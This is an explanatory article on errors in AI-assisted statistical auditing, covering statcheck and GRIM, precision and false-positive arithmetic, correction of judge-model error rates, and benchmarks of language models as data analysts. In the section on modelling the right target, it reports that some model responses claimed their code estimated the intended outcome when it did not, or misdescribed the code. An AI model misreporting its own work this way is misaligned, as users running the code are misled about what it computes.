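# Errors in AI-assisted statistical auditing and how they are detected

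## Statistical audits and the parts a language model can play in them

A statistical audit checks whether the numbers, analyses and conclusions in a piece of work are correct. The work can be a journal article, a company's account of how well its product performs, or a table of test scores. For a long time, peer reviewers and the occasional determined reader did this checking. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of it. They also run their own statistical analyses, which need auditing too. Both kinds of work contain errors, and many are hard to notice because the code still runs and the prose reads well.

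An audit asks some or all of four questions:

1. Do the reported numbers agree with each other?
2. Do the data and the code give those numbers?
3. Was the method right for the question?
4. Does the conclusion follow from the results?

Checking whether the numbers agree requires only the text. Reproduction, which means getting the same result again from the same data, requires the data and usually the code. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had language models attempt something close to this for 180 published studies. Judging the method requires knowledge of how the study ran and what it was for. The conclusion can be wrong even when everything before it is right. For example, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a test of models as paper reviewers, describes changing "performs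 comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods", a claim stronger than the results support.

The idea of working through such questions in order predates language models. Nuijten (2019), a researcher at Tilburg University who studies errors in psychology papers, proposed four steps in a talk: check that the statistics are consistent, reanalyse the data in the original way, try other reasonable analyses, and only then repeat the study on new people. She argues in *Assessing and improving robustness of psychological research findings in four steps* that it makes sense to verify the reported numbers first because replications take time and money. The fourth step falls outside an audit in the sense used here because it involves collecting new data.

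In an invented study, thirty people take a memory test, fifteen after a sleep programme and fifteen without it, and the programme group scores higher. The paper reports t(28) = 2.20, p = .036, d = 0.80. The 2.20 is the test statistic, which compares the difference between the groups with the difference that chance variation would typically produce. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating that chance variation. It equals the number of people minus one for each of the two group averages. The p-value of .036 is the probability of a test statistic at least this far from zero if the programme made no difference, and by convention researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below .05. The 0.80 is an effect size, which measures how big the difference is, here in units of the spread between individuals.

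### Analyst, auditor and judge

A language model can play three roles in a statistical audit. An analyst model carries out the statistical analysis. An auditor model looks for errors in someone else's analysis. A flag is the auditor's claim that a particular passage, number or method is wrong. A judge model decides whether a flag is right. One model can fill all three roles, and it may work as an agent, taking several steps and using tools such as a code interpreter.

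Errors can enter at each point. Suppose the sleep study used three memory tests. An analyst model computes everything correctly but copies the p-value of the second test into the sentence about the first, so the paper now has t(28) = 2.20, p = .01. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) is about misattributed numbers of this general kind in papers that AI agents wrote.

Suppose an auditor model checks a different paper, which contains no mistake. This paper also involves three tests, and because more tests mean more chances of a fluke, its author multiplied each p-value by three (a Bonferroni correction). The paper correctly reports t(28) = 2.20, p = .11. The auditor recomputes p = .036 from the t value and degrees of freedom, overlooks the correction and flags the .11 as an error. A judge model then receives the flag and the sentence reporting the result, but not the methods section that explains the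 correction. It also calculates .036 and upholds the flag. The two models' agreement is very weak evidence of an error, because both did the same calculation without accounting for the correction.

### Recomputing a p-value

Software was raising the kind of false flag in that example years before anyone asked a chatbot to review a paper. A mechanical check uses a fixed computation and doesn't involve a model reading the paper. The best known is statcheck, a free package for the statistical programming language R. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes its four steps. The program converts an article to plain text. It searches that text for results in the exact format that the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes, such as "t(28) = 2.20, p = .01". It then recomputes the p-value from the test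 statistic and the degrees of freedom, and compares the result with the p-value in the article.

If an article reports t(28) = 2.20 with p = .01, statcheck marks an inconsistency, because the recomputed two-sided p-value, which counts differences in either direction, is about .036. Both values are below .05, so the result is still significant. *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (Nuijten, 2018) gives an example where the result is no longer significant. An article reports t(58) = 1.91, p < .05, but the recomputed value is .06. The program calls an error that moves a result across the .05 line a gross inconsistency.

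Checks of reported p-values need to allow for rounding. If a paper reports t(28) = 2.0, p < .05, the recomputed p-value is .055, which looks inconsistent with the reported one. But the printed 2.0 could be rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, which corresponds to p-values between .0498 and .0613. Because part of that range is below .05, statcheck does not flag the result.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 psychology articles and extracted 258,105 results from the 16,695 articles that had any it could read. Of those articles, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% at least one gross inconsistency. Of the individual results, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results that authors presented as significant (1.56%) than among the rest (0.97%), which is consistent with authors double-checking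 the results they dislike, but also with other explanations.

An inconsistency flagged by statcheck does not show which number is wrong. Someone who types F(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03 produces a gross inconsistency even though the reported p-value is correct. The program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, also cautions that the check establishes only whether a set of numbers is consistent.

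### The dispute over statcheck's flags

The main evidence on how often a flag is right comes from comparing statcheck with people. For *Willingness to Share Research Data* (2011), Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar recorded the results in 49 psychology articles and checked them for errors. Nuijten and colleagues then ran statcheck on 48 of those articles for *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) and estimated its accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on settings and assumptions.

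Thomas Schmidt, an experimental psychologist at Kaiserslautern, took a much less favorable view of the new counts. He had already complained in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) that statcheck cannot handle corrected p-values. Pleunes (2025) reprints the counts in full in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden. With its search for one-sided tests switched on, statcheck raised 48 flags for ordinary inconsistencies, and 29 of them matched an error in the hand-checked set. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, was therefore 60.4%.

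Accuracy still looks high because nearly all results are fine and the program doesn't flag them. A program that never flagged anything would be about 95% accurate on these articles. Schmidt has the stronger argument on this point.

He does less well on the flags themselves. Of the 19 that did not match, seven concerned results printed as "p = .000", which is impossible, since a p-value can be tiny but never exactly zero. Another eleven concerned a Huynh-Feldt correction, an adjustment to the degrees of freedom for studies that measure the same people repeatedly. The authors had printed the corrected p-value next to the uncorrected degrees of freedom. Count those eighteen as errors and 47 of the 48 flags are right. So the same flags are 60% right or 98% right, and the choice depends on what the auditor claims to have found. As an answer to "do these numbers agree with each other?", the flags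 on the Huynh-Feldt results are correct. As an accusation that the author got the analysis wrong, they are false. (The validity study's own table misprinted the one remaining false flag as five. Pleunes noticed while recalculating the percentages, and Nuijten and colleagues fixed it.)

Corrected p-values were more common than the developers first thought. Their original search for the word "Bonferroni" had found it in 0.3% of articles. In the later study, they examined articles that used various corrections and attributed 97 of 798 inconsistencies, about 12%, to the correction. For Greenhouse-Geisser, a common adjustment for repeated measurements, the share was a third, which is a serious false-flag problem in fields that routinely use repeated-measures designs. The overall share is still too small for corrections to explain why half of all psychology papers have an inconsistency.

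One-sided tests can lead statcheck to flag correct results and miss real errors. A one-sided test counts only differences in the direction the researcher predicted, which halves the p-value when the difference is in that direction, so t(28) = 2.20 gives .018. If statcheck finds "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" anywhere in the article, it accepts a p-value that would fit a one-sided test. But the word may refer to some other analysis in the paper. In the comparison with hand checking, this search reduced the false flags from 26 to 19 but caused statcheck to miss five of 34 real errors. If the difference in the example runs against the prediction, the correct one-sided p-value is .98, which statcheck wrongly flags.

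Of the 1,120 hand-recorded results, statcheck found 685, or 61.2%. In a comment on Nuijten's article, Schmidt assumes that errors are as common among the results it missed as among the rest, and so calculates its recall, the share of all errors that it flags, as 51.8%. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the program on 187 short strings of text. It missed results written with a semicolon in place of a comma, with square brackets, or with an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value. It also treated 43 of 52 invented statistics, named after the upper- and lower-case letters of the alphabet, as chi-square tests (tests for counts in categories). Böschen's tests show which formats fail, but not how often authors use them.

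Wrong flags mattered to the people whose papers were flagged in public, even if a person could check each flag in a minute. The German Psychological Society protested in a letter, demanding that anyone who posts a false positive remove it at once (DGP, 2016). Researchers who use statcheck carefully treat its output as a list of places to look. *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) checked statcheck's classifications by hand, and *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* looked up every flagged result in the paper it came from.

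Using statcheck during peer review may well reduce reporting inconsistencies. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compared two journals that adopted the tool with two similar journals that did not, across more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that used it. The study did not assign journals at random, so other differences between them may have contributed.

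### Testing whether a mean is possible

The other classic mechanical check, the GRIM test ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"), needs no test statistic. Nicholas Brown and James Heathers devised it to check whether an average could have come from whole numbers. Say twenty people each answer one question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the paper gives a mean of 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so 3.47 is impossible.

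With twenty people, only twenty of the hundred possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a mean with random decimals would fail GRIM four times out of five. The test weakens as the sample grows, and at a hundred answers it can't detect any errors because every two-decimal ending is possible. For a percentage with one decimal place, that limit is about a thousand answers.

A correct mean can also fail the GRIM test. If one of the twenty people skipped the question, the mean could be 66/19, which rounds to 3.47, and the paper's only fault would be not mentioning the missing answer. If each person's score was itself an average of three questions, there were sixty answers, and 208/60 also rounds to 3.47. Pleunes recounts that Brown and Heathers themselves mistook a composite measure in one article for a single question, though the article had described it correctly.

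### Errors that leave the numbers consistent

Both tools check only whether certain kinds of reported numbers agree with each other. In a different version of the sleep study, fifteen people take the memory test before and after the programme, and the analyst treats the thirty scores as if they came from thirty different people. The correct test compares each person's two scores and has 14 degrees of freedom. The paper reports t(28) = 2.20, p = .036, and statcheck finds no error because it recomputes the same p-value.

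A paper can use the wrong statistical test and still report its result correctly. Böschen points to a related case, in which a paper should have corrected for multiple tests but did not, and statcheck confirms the uncorrected p-values as consistent. The program also flags some papers that did make the correction.

An attentive reader could catch the sleep study's mistake from the text alone by noticing "fifteen participants" on one page and 28 degrees of freedom on another. This requires understanding the sentences, and language models offered some hope of automating it. In the opinion piece *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, Kaurov and Oreskes expected models that reason well about mathematics and logic to find subtler flaws than earlier software could, across the whole scholarly record.

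Pleunes gave the model a more modest role, having it read the articles while ordinary code did the arithmetic. His script used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed, to extract test results reported in any format. It found 805 of 869 hand-recorded results (92.6%), compared with 61.2% for statcheck. This comparison somewhat favors the script, because he left out eight articles whose tables were missing from the files. On the stricter definition of an error, 60 of the script's 64 flags were right. The other four occurred because the model misread "<" as ">" three times and a one-sided test as two-sided once.

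The same approach did badly on GRIM. A test result usually sits in one place in the text, but a mean, its sample size and its scale type may be pages apart. The model often failed to identify whether GRIM applied to a given mean.

Asking a model to judge a paper's method goes well beyond asking it to copy out numbers. A model that reads the whole paper can flag a study that counted fifteen participants as thirty. It can also wrongly flag a study that did test thirty people but whose paper described them badly, and recomputing the p-value will not show which of the two has happened.

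## What the arithmetic of error rates allows an audit to conclude

Someone who knows a study well can usually tell whether a flag is right, but an audit of thousands of results raises too many flags to check this way. Its readers depend instead on error rates measured on a smaller set of results in which the errors are already known. Suppose an auditor model checks 1,000 reported results, of which 50 (5%) contain an error. It flags 40 of those 50, and also 95 of the 950 correct results.

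| | Contains an error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The auditor catches 40 of 50 errors, so its recall is 80%. Of its 135 flags, 40 are right, so its precision is about 30% and its false-flag share is about 70%. It does not flag 855 of the 950 correct results, so its specificity is 90%.

If 5% of results contain errors, an auditor that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct results will be wrong most times it raises a flag. In 1,000 results, it would raise 40 right flags and 95 wrong ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are right, would be about 30%. If 20% of the results contained errors, the same auditor would raise 160 right flags and 80 wrong ones, for a precision of 67%. At 1%, it would raise 8 right flags and 99 wrong ones, for a precision of 7%. Precision measured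 on documents full of planted errors is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary papers. For half the flags to be right when 5% of results are wrong, an auditor that still catches 80% of errors would need a specificity of about 96%.

Rare categories cause the same problem outside auditing. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to sort sentences that cite an AI model by whether the scientists had merely mentioned the model, used it, or customized it with further training. Only about 0.3% of publications in 2024 customized a model, while 3.6% only mentioned or used one. If the classifier wrongly moved 5% of that larger group into the customized category, the 0.3% would look like 0.48%. Missing 5% of the publications that did customize a model would hardly change the figure. Trišović and colleagues estimate that, over five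 years, uncorrected labels from a frontier model would overstate customization by 124%.

### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

In the table above, "false-positive rate" could mean the 10% of correct results that the auditor flagged or the 70% of flags that were wrong. Statisticians normally mean the first, but papers on AI reviewers often mean the second. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran AI reviewers on clean copies of recent preprints and defined the rate as the share of flags that their adjudication found clearly false. Their own reviewer, Skepthical, scored 2.8% on astrophysics papers (3 of 106 flags). Trišović and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 2.8%, but they mean that the classifier mistook 2.8% of the sentences that only mention a model for sentences that report using one. In the same paper, they report a false-positive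 rate of 0% for their method of finding citations, by which they mean that none of the citations it detected were wrong.

In the hand-checked psychology articles, 19 of statcheck's 48 flags did not match an error in the hand-checked set, so 40% of its flags were false. Those 19 were 2.9% of the 651 results statcheck read that the set counted as correct. Either percentage could be called the "false-positive rate", so a defender and a critic of statcheck could quote rates from the same run that differ by a factor of fourteen.

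Error rates for reviewers of whole papers are usually flag-based because flags are easy to count, whereas nobody knows how many correct statements a paper contains. But the flag-based rate can rise even when the reviewer raises fewer false flags. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a longer and more structured prompt, its false flags on machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%. Flags left unresolved after adjudication also count toward the total but not as false, so subtracting this rate from 100% can overstate precision.

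A false alarm is more likely somewhere in a whole paper than on any single result. If an auditor with a specificity of 99% checks forty results in a paper that has no errors, it will flag at least one of them about a third of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent. Researchers who run many analyses get chance findings in much the same way. Trišović and colleagues had to correct for this build-up of errors because they counted a paper as adopting a model if even one sentence seemed to show it, so papers with more citing sentences had more chances to be misclassified.

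### Correcting an observed error rate

Often an audit produces only a share of flagged items, and the reader wants to know how many errors there really are. The flagged items consist of the errors that the auditor caught and the correct items that it wrongly flagged:

observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (recall + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

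and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for judge models.

Suppose the auditor flags 30% of items, with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The true error rate is then (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 29%. This is close to the flagged rate because the missed errors and false flags nearly cancel. In 1,000 items there would be about 286 errors, of which the auditor misses 57, and it wrongly flags 71 of the 714 correct items. It therefore misjudges 128 items even though its total is about right.

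That cancellation depends on how common errors are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the true error rate at which the raw rate switches from too high to too low: (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − recall)]. For this auditor it is one third, so the raw rate is too high when fewer than a third of items contain errors. When 5% of items contain errors, the raw rate is 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate.

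The correction would fix this if anyone knew the specificity exactly. The table below keeps recall at 80% and changes only the specificity.

| Specificity | Corrected rate if 30% of items are flagged | Corrected rate if 13.5% of items are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33.3% | 11.3% |
| 92% | 30.6% | 7.6% |
| 90% | 28.6% | 5.0% |
| 88% | 26.5% | 2.2% |
| 85% | 23.1% | −2.3% |

When the auditor flags 30% of items, the corrected rate is between 23% and 33%, whichever row is right. When it flags 13.5%, the corrected rate ranges from 11% down to a negative number, which is impossible. Specificity is hard to estimate precisely enough to tell which row is right. If the auditor leaves 90 of 100 hand-labeled correct items unflagged, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

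*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge model to check whether products recommended by language models existed in a shop's or film site's catalogue. For the film data, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In a few small groups of papers, Trišović and colleagues' correction similarly subtracted more cases than they had observed, and they left out the absolute figures for those groups.

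The correction for an auditor's errors divides by recall + specificity − 1, which is small when the auditor is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. When the denominator is zero, the auditor flags errors and correct items at the same rate, so the share it flags carries no information about the true error rate.

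### Confidence intervals for corrected rates

Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the items the model judged and the smaller set that people labelled. Its formula weights the uncertainty about specificity by (1 − true rate)² and the uncertainty about recall by (true rate)². If 5% of items contain errors, those weights are 0.90 and 0.0025. When errors are rare, most hand-labelling effort should therefore go to correct items. People testing an auditor can easily get this wrong because they tend to collect errors. In this example, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels suggests roughly four or five correct items for each error.

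Even so, with 1,000 audited items and a hand-labelled set of 100 errors and 100 correct items, the 95% interval for the 5% example is wide, from zero to about 12%. Auditing a million more items with the same model would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the hand-labelled set.

In simulations with a judge that had 90% recall and 70% specificity, intervals built from the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. In a further test, GPT-4.1-mini judged which of two chatbot answers was better on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on such pairs. The corrected intervals contained the win rate from the human votes in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

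A blunter option is to ignore the model and have people label a random sample of items. Lee and colleagues compared the two for the same number of human labels, and on Chatbot Arena the human-only estimate was more precise for all seven judge models they tried. Their condition is demanding when errors are rare. If recall and specificity are equal and errors affect 5% of items, both need to be about 96% before the corrected estimate wins, even with unlimited model judgements. For someone who only wants an error rate, a random sample and a patient expert are often the better buy. (The model's flags still help someone who wants to find and fix the errors.)

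In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had a better judge and a question that suited the method. They measured how often two reviewers of the same paper make the same criticism, using GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. After correction for the judge's errors, two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 20.9% of pairs (95% interval 16.2% to 25.4%), and two human reviewers did so in 3.4%.

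The correction matters far more for the human figure. A judge with this specificity calls 3.2% of unrelated pairs similar, so a true rate of 3.4% would be measured as about 6%, and half of the apparent matches would be false. For a human paired with an AI, the corrected figure was 5.1%, with an interval of 0.3% to 9.0%. The gap between AI pairs and human pairs is large enough to remain despite this uncertainty, but the data do not support a claim that AI reviewers overlap with humans more than humans overlap with each other.

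*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the rates in two arms of an experiment separately and included the uncertainty in recall and specificity in the interval for the difference between the corrected rates. The calculation allowed for a recall below 100% even where the judge had missed nothing in the labelled data. The interval included zero, so the paper made no headline claim from it.

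These calculations are valid only if recall and specificity are the same in the audited material as in the labelled set, although the share of errors may differ, as Lee and colleagues stress. This is doubtful when the labelled errors are planted, since they may be easier to spot than the mistakes authors make. If the auditor's recall is 80% on planted errors but only 60% on natural ones, the 30% of items flagged in the earlier example implies a true error rate of 40%, but the standard correction would give 29%. The confidence interval doesn't account for this bias.

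### Estimating the errors that two audits both missed

Two independent audits of the same material can give a rough estimate of how many errors remain, without anyone planting errors first. Suppose one audit finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, with 12 on both lists. The second audit found 12 of the first one's 30, which suggests a recall of 40%. If its 24 errors are 40% of the total, there are 60 errors altogether. The two lists contain 42 different errors (30 + 24 − 12), so by this estimate both audits missed 18.

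*Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) attributes the estimate to the mathematician George Pólya, who proposed multiplying the number of errors found by each of two proofreaders and dividing by the number found by both. His argument assumes that the proofreaders are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to find an error because the first found it.

The estimate also requires that the flagged errors be real. Suppose 6 of the 30 and 6 of the 24 were false flags, with none shared. The audits would then have found 24 and 18 real errors, with the same 12 in common, and the estimated total would be 36 instead of 60. Someone therefore has to check both lists before estimating the total.

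Two language models can easily violate the independence condition. Suppose the papers contain 100 errors, including 40 of a kind that neither model ever detects. Of the other 60, the models independently find 30 and 24, with 12 in common. The calculation again gives a total of 60, which is correct for the detectable errors only. It therefore puts the number of missed errors at 18, when the models actually missed 58.

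Milder dependence also lowers the estimate. If two models each find 50 of 100 errors independently, about 25 should be on both lists. If both find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, 35 might be on both, and the estimated total drops from 100 to about 71. The two lists together would contain 65 errors, so an auditor would conclude that the models missed about 6 errors when they had missed 35.

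For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, so an estimate of missed errors can be checked against a known total. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and running the same model again found no more. If two runs both found the same 71, their overlap would suggest that none were missed, although 29 remained. Different systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information that a reader needed.

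Choosing models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judge models from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider. The high overlap between AI reviewers in the study by Kim and colleagues is less direct evidence, because each reviewer could list at most five criticisms and the overlap may partly reflect similar ideas of what matters most.

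Dependence can also make the estimate much too high, because a program that recomputes p-values and a reviewer who considers only study design will have few findings in common. If they have none in common, the formula requires dividing by zero. For two similar language models, though, the usual risk is that the estimate is too low, so it is safer to treat it as a rough minimum.

### Errors behind a high precision

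Many audits report precision but not recall, because people can check only what was flagged. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured both. They built a checker from GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, and themselves reviewed all 316 flags it raised in 60 papers. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them on average.

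If recall was also 60% in the published papers, the 263 confirmed mistakes came from a total of about 438, and about 175 went unflagged. Dividing confirmed errors by recall doesn't require counting the correct statements in a paper, but it depends just as heavily on planted errors resembling natural ones. Any count of errors at AI conferences that relies on such a checker has the same uncertainty.

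A model can achieve high precision by raising only the points it is surest of. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark from human reviews, with precision defined as the share of a model's criticisms that a judge model rated correct, significant and well supported, and recall as the share of good human criticisms that the model also raised. When GPT-5.4 was limited to five criticisms per review, its precision was 93.8% and its recall was 26.6%. With a limit of fifteen, recall rose to 42.3% and precision rose slightly to 95.5%, so the low recall came partly from the limit, and the extra criticisms were no worse than the first few.

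Someone relying on audited work needs to know the error rate among the results that the auditor didn't flag. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates this as the original error rate times the share of errors missed, divided by the share of items left unreviewed. If an auditor flags ten of the 50 errors in the 1,000 results described at the start, and nothing else, its precision is 100%, but 40 errors remain among the 990 unflagged results. That is an error rate of 4.0%, down from 5%. The auditor that was wrong in 70% of its flags leaves ten errors among 865 unflagged results, or 1.2%, but someone has to work through its 95 false flags.

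## Tests of models as data analysts

How much to trust a flag depends on how often the checked work is wrong, and nobody has a general error rate for analyses that language models run. The closest substitute is a test in which researchers give a model a dataset and a question, then compare its result with an answer they worked out beforehand. These tests count errors without using an auditor, so missed errors and false flags don't distort the count. However, the researchers' answer must be correct, and the question should have only one good answer.

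Early tests, from 2023 to early 2025, were undemanding. Researchers ran the same analyses in ChatGPT and in SPSS, a menu-driven statistics program, and checked whether the outputs agreed. Agreement mostly shows that ChatGPT did the arithmetic correctly, because SPSS runs whatever test the user picks. The versions of ChatGPT tested are also long out of date. In most newer tests, the model has to choose the method itself.

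### Five types of error

*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDABench, a benchmark with 527 questions about real scientific data and 6,000 about synthetic data, which a program generated from known equations so that the right answers could be computed. Fifteen models answered 2,400 of the synthetic questions. GPT-5.4 did best, with 58.3% of its open-ended answers right. It scored 94.8% on questions that only require describing the data, 67.3% on inferences from a sample and 34.5% on predictions.

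Multiple-choice options did not always improve accuracy. The wrong options often come from changing one step of the correct calculation, so they can match the result of a plausible mistake. On questions about the effect of an intervention, GPT-5.4 got 52.8% right without options and 40.8% with them.

Shi and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by the first step that failed. The examples below are invented and concern a sleep programme meant to improve memory.

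| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The analysis answers a different question | The model reports whether good sleepers have better memories, when the question was whether the programme helps |
| Variable | The analysis uses the wrong data column | The model takes scores from the practice round instead of the real test |
| Function | The method is wrong, or the model applies it wrongly | The model compares the same people's scores before and after as if they came from different people |
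| Relationship | The model misjudges how variables are connected | Older people sleep less and remember less, and the model puts the whole memory gap down to sleep |
| Conclusion | The final claim does not follow from the analysis | The model gets p = .20 and concludes that the programme has no effect |

The types of error models make vary with the task. Shi and colleagues give each rate as a share of the answers in which that error could occur. Function errors were most common in prediction tasks (37.7%) and also frequent in inferences from a sample (23.0%). Relationship errors reached 32.1% when the task was to explain a mechanism and 29.9% when it was to explore data for patterns. Conclusion errors were rarer and peaked at 10.2% in inferences from a sample, where models misjudged statistical significance.

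### Answering a different question

A scope error is easy to miss when the request sounds complete. For example, a child-protection hotline might want to rank calls by the risk to the child if nobody investigates. Its records show whether someone reported the child again within six months, but staff investigated many of these cases, and some families got help as a result.

Suppose that staff investigated 80 of 100 high-risk families, and that 8 of those 80 had another report, as did 10 of the 20 they did not investigate. The recorded rate is 18%, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, the risk without an investigation is about 50%. Among lower-risk families, whom staff never investigate, the rate is 20%. A prediction model trained on all the records will therefore rank the lower-risk families as riskier than the high-risk ones. Checking the model's accuracy against the records would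 not reveal this error, because the model predicts the recorded outcome well.

One remedy is to train only on the cases that staff did not investigate. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic would write code that applies this remedy or an equivalent one. They used three settings in which past decisions had shaped the outcomes: child welfare, a healthcare programme for patients with complex needs, and job training. They tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in September. With seven versions of the prompt and 30 requests for each, they collected 9,240 responses. The table gives the share of responses whose code targeted the right outcome, for three of the seven prompts.

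| Information in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and data only | August | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Task and data only | September | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Also how decisions affect outcomes | August | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Also how decisions affect outcomes | September | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and procedure | August | 99% | 100% | 99% |
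| Exact target, assumption and procedure | September | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models nearly always wrote the right code when the prompt described how decisions affect outcomes. Without that description they seldom did, except on the job-training dataset. Zhang and Coston suspect the models were already familiar with that dataset, which is a standard one in research on cause and effect.

Many responses named the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code. When given only the task and the data, the newer models did this in 57% of child-welfare responses (86 of 150), and 63 of those 86 warned that the predictions did not estimate the risk without an investigation. Someone who ran the code without reading the explanation would not learn of the flaw. False reassurance was less common. When prompts described the situation, 8.1% of the August models' responses claimed to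 estimate the right outcome when the code did not, or misdescribed the code, compared with 2 of 1,350 responses from the September models.

Zhang and Coston did not run the code, so these results depend on a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, reading it. The judge looks reliable here because its verdict on the code matched an author's in 104 of 105 responses from the newer models.

The lowest figures also look worse than they are. The barest prompt did not state the intended target, so a model that predicted the recorded outcome and said so had arguably done what the user asked. In the healthcare data, only 0.9% of patient records showed enrolment in the programme, so leaving those records out would probably change few predictions.

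Training only on the uninvestigated cases assumes that they resemble the others in every relevant way that the data do not record. This assumption would fail if, for example, hotline staff left families alone because of something reassuring in a phone call that was never entered in the database. When the prompt told models to use this procedure and their code did so, the newer models named any such assumption in 21% of responses and the August models in 2.4%. An auditor therefore often has to identify the assumption before checking it.

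### Choosing the wrong method

A function error can leave every printed number in order. Ten people take a test before and after a course. Their scores rise by 2 points on average, the rises have a standard deviation of 2, and the scores at each time have a standard deviation of 5. The right test works with the ten rises:

standard error = 2 / √10 = 0.63, so t(9) = 2 / 0.63 = 3.16 and p is about .01

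An analyst model might instead treat the twenty scores as coming from twenty people:

standard error = √(5²/10 + 5²/10) = 2.24, so t(18) = 2 / 2.24 = 0.89 and p is about .38

People differ from each other here by much more than a 2-point rise. The paired test removes those differences by comparing each person with themselves. The other test doesn't, so it fails to detect the improvement.

As with the fifteen people counted as thirty in the sleep study, the code runs and statcheck accepts the result, but a careful reader could spot the error from the degrees of freedom. Rerunning the faulty code on the same data would give .38 again. If the paper prints the standard deviation of the rises, a program could calculate 3.16 from it and find that this doesn't match the reported 0.89. Someone who opens the data would see each participant number twice. A test with an answer key would catch the mistake,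 since .01 and .38 lead to opposite decisions.

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents P-Bench, a test of AI agents as data analysts built from economics papers, biology papers and biostatistics teaching material. In each of its 425 tasks, the agent gets a scientific question, a dataset and a description of the data. The agent chooses a method, runs code in R, and reports a p-value and a decision at the .05 level. Miao and colleagues took the correct answers from logged runs of the original analysis, or of their own reconstruction of it, and had reviewers trained in statistics check every task. The 222 hard tasks need a specialised method, such as Cox regression for survival times, or contain deliberately damaged data.

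They scored the decision alone, and then the decision together with the p-value. They compared p-values on the z scale, where .05 becomes 1.96 and .01 becomes 2.58, and counted a difference below 0.5 as close. That is fairly lenient, since .036 counts as close to .01.

| Model | Easy tasks: right decision | Easy tasks: p-value also close | Hard tasks: right decision | Hard tasks: p-value also close |
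|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Fisher-R1 (14B) | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

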